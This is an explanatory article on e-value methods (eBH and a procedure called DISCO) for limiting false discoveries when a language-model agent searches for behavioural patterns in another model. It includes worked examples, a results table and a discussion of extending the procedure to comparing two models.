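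eBH, an e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, tests many hypotheses at once. With $K$ hypotheses and a target false discovery rate $\alpha$, it reports the hypotheses with the $k$ largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. For example, suppose there are ten hypotheses, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the five largest e-values are 60, 40, 36, 30 and 8. The corresponding thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. The fourth e-value passes and no later one does, so eBH reports four hypotheses, even though the largest e-value, 60, is below the 100 needed to report one hypothesis alone.

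The proof is short. Every reported hypothesis has $E \ge K/(\alpha k)$, so $1/k \le \alpha E/K$. The false share of the findings is the sum of $1/k$ over the false ones, and hence

$$\text{false share} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{null true}} E.$$

The sum has at most $K$ terms, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds however the hypotheses are related, unlike the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee. This matters because hypotheses about models often overlap, such as "writes shorter responses" and "uses fewer headings".

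### How many of an agent's findings are false

Madras and colleagues applied these ideas to five tasks in which one language model looks for patterns in the behaviour of another:

- when recipes are longer in French than in English
- when responses avoid a list of hedging words
- when pictures of cats favour a particular coat colour
- when people in pictures are disproportionately right-handed
- when a model completes mirror images correctly

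The first five search strategies tried were existing ones that rely on the agent's judgment or on raw rates, without statistical testing. The simplest is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate uses an investigator agent, which chooses its queries in rounds and logs everything it has seen.

To find out how many of the reported patterns were real, the team tested each one on 100 new queries. If a pattern isn't real, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5, while real patterns rarely do. Doubling the share of all reported patterns with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the false discovery rate. For example, if three of eight patterns have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 75 per cent.

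The team summarises the rates for the five strategies as 0.4 to 0.95, but rates on single tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. These poor results are a reason to distrust any list of differences produced only by a language model reading transcripts. They don't apply directly to Google DeepMind's diffing agents, which have different instructions, more built-in scepticism and a second model for comparison.

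A simple correction uses half of the query budget for the search and the other half for fresh tests of whatever the search returned, then applies eBH with a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. This reduced the rate to around the target on average, but not in every case. On the handedness task, the rate was still 29 per cent for patterns that the model had reported about itself, perhaps because some of them were too loosely worded to test properly. The correction also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36 per cent on average, for the same total number of queries.

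Part of the loss comes from having to fix $K$ before the search begins. The proof takes $K$ outside the average, which is valid only if $K$ doesn't depend on the results. The safe choice is the largest number of hypotheses the query budget allows. In the recipe task, 900 queries in batches of 30 allow at most 30 hypotheses. If a search tests only ten, eBH still requires three times as much evidence for each as it would with $K=10$.

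### DISCO

Their new method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one that is still open.
2. Write a fresh batch of queries for it, send them to the model and compute a p-value. The choice of statistical test is fixed before the first batch.
3. Convert the p-value to an e-value and multiply it into the hypothesis's running total.
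4. Close the hypothesis for good if its total reaches 50 or it has had three batches. In the experiments, DISCO also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99.
5. When the budget runs out, apply eBH with $K$ equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

The part of the system that chooses hypotheses receives only a rating of the evidence for each one (weak, moderate or strong), not the model's responses. This limits how much the results can influence $K$, tightly enough that a correction can be calculated. The guarantee does not cover the small chance that a false hypothesis reaches 50 by luck. The calculated bound on that chance averaged about 3 per cent per run.

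The table shows average results per run. A finding counts as confirmed if its p-value on the 100 new queries was 0.05 or less.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | Confirmed, text | False discovery rate, images | Confirmed, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
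| Similar search to DISCO, $K$ fixed in advance | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| Reporting any e-value above 10 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

DISCO confirmed over 60 per cent more patterns than the similar search with a fixed $K$. The figures for DISCO combine two versions, one that hid the responses from the part that chooses hypotheses and one that didn't. Hiding them didn't seem to hurt, and on the text tasks the version that hid them confirmed more patterns, 8.9 against 5.3.

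Reporting every hypothesis whose e-value passes 10, shown in the last row of the table, is much simpler than DISCO and did about as well, though it doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. This rule exceeded its target rate in simulations where real patterns were rare, so the guarantee matters most when an agent proposes many bad hypotheses. DISCO also wasn't the best on every task. On mirror images, it confirmed about one pattern per run, while the plain investigator agent confirmed 2.25 along with many false ones.

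Confirmation is also limited because the same kind of agent wrote the queries for both the search and the confirmation, and language models built the automatic raters. In one confirmed pattern, prompts about gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts about aggressive ones. Prompts from a writer with a different idea of a gentle cat might give a different result, and Madras and colleagues leave that question to future work.

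### From one model to two

Each run of the five tasks uses a searching model and a target but tests only the target's behaviour, so none of the tasks compares two models. The recipe task comes closest, but it compares one model's French recipes with the same model's English ones.

The procedure should work for model diffing with little change, because it needs only a valid p-value from each fresh batch. The null hypothesis would be that B shows a trait no more often than A on a given kind of prompt. Each batch would go to both models, and McNemar's test would supply the p-value. The procedure assumes that a model's response depends only on the current prompt, not on earlier queries. A provider that updates its model halfway through the search would violate this assumption.

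Comparing two models would take more responses, since every query now needs one from each model. Testing a claim about which kinds of prompts they differ on would take even more. To show that B adds safety warnings particularly on medical prompts, a test has to reject the null hypothesis that the gap between the models is no larger on medical prompts than on others. This requires responses from both models on both kinds of prompt, so a budget of 900 queries would cover far fewer hypotheses than it did for recipes.
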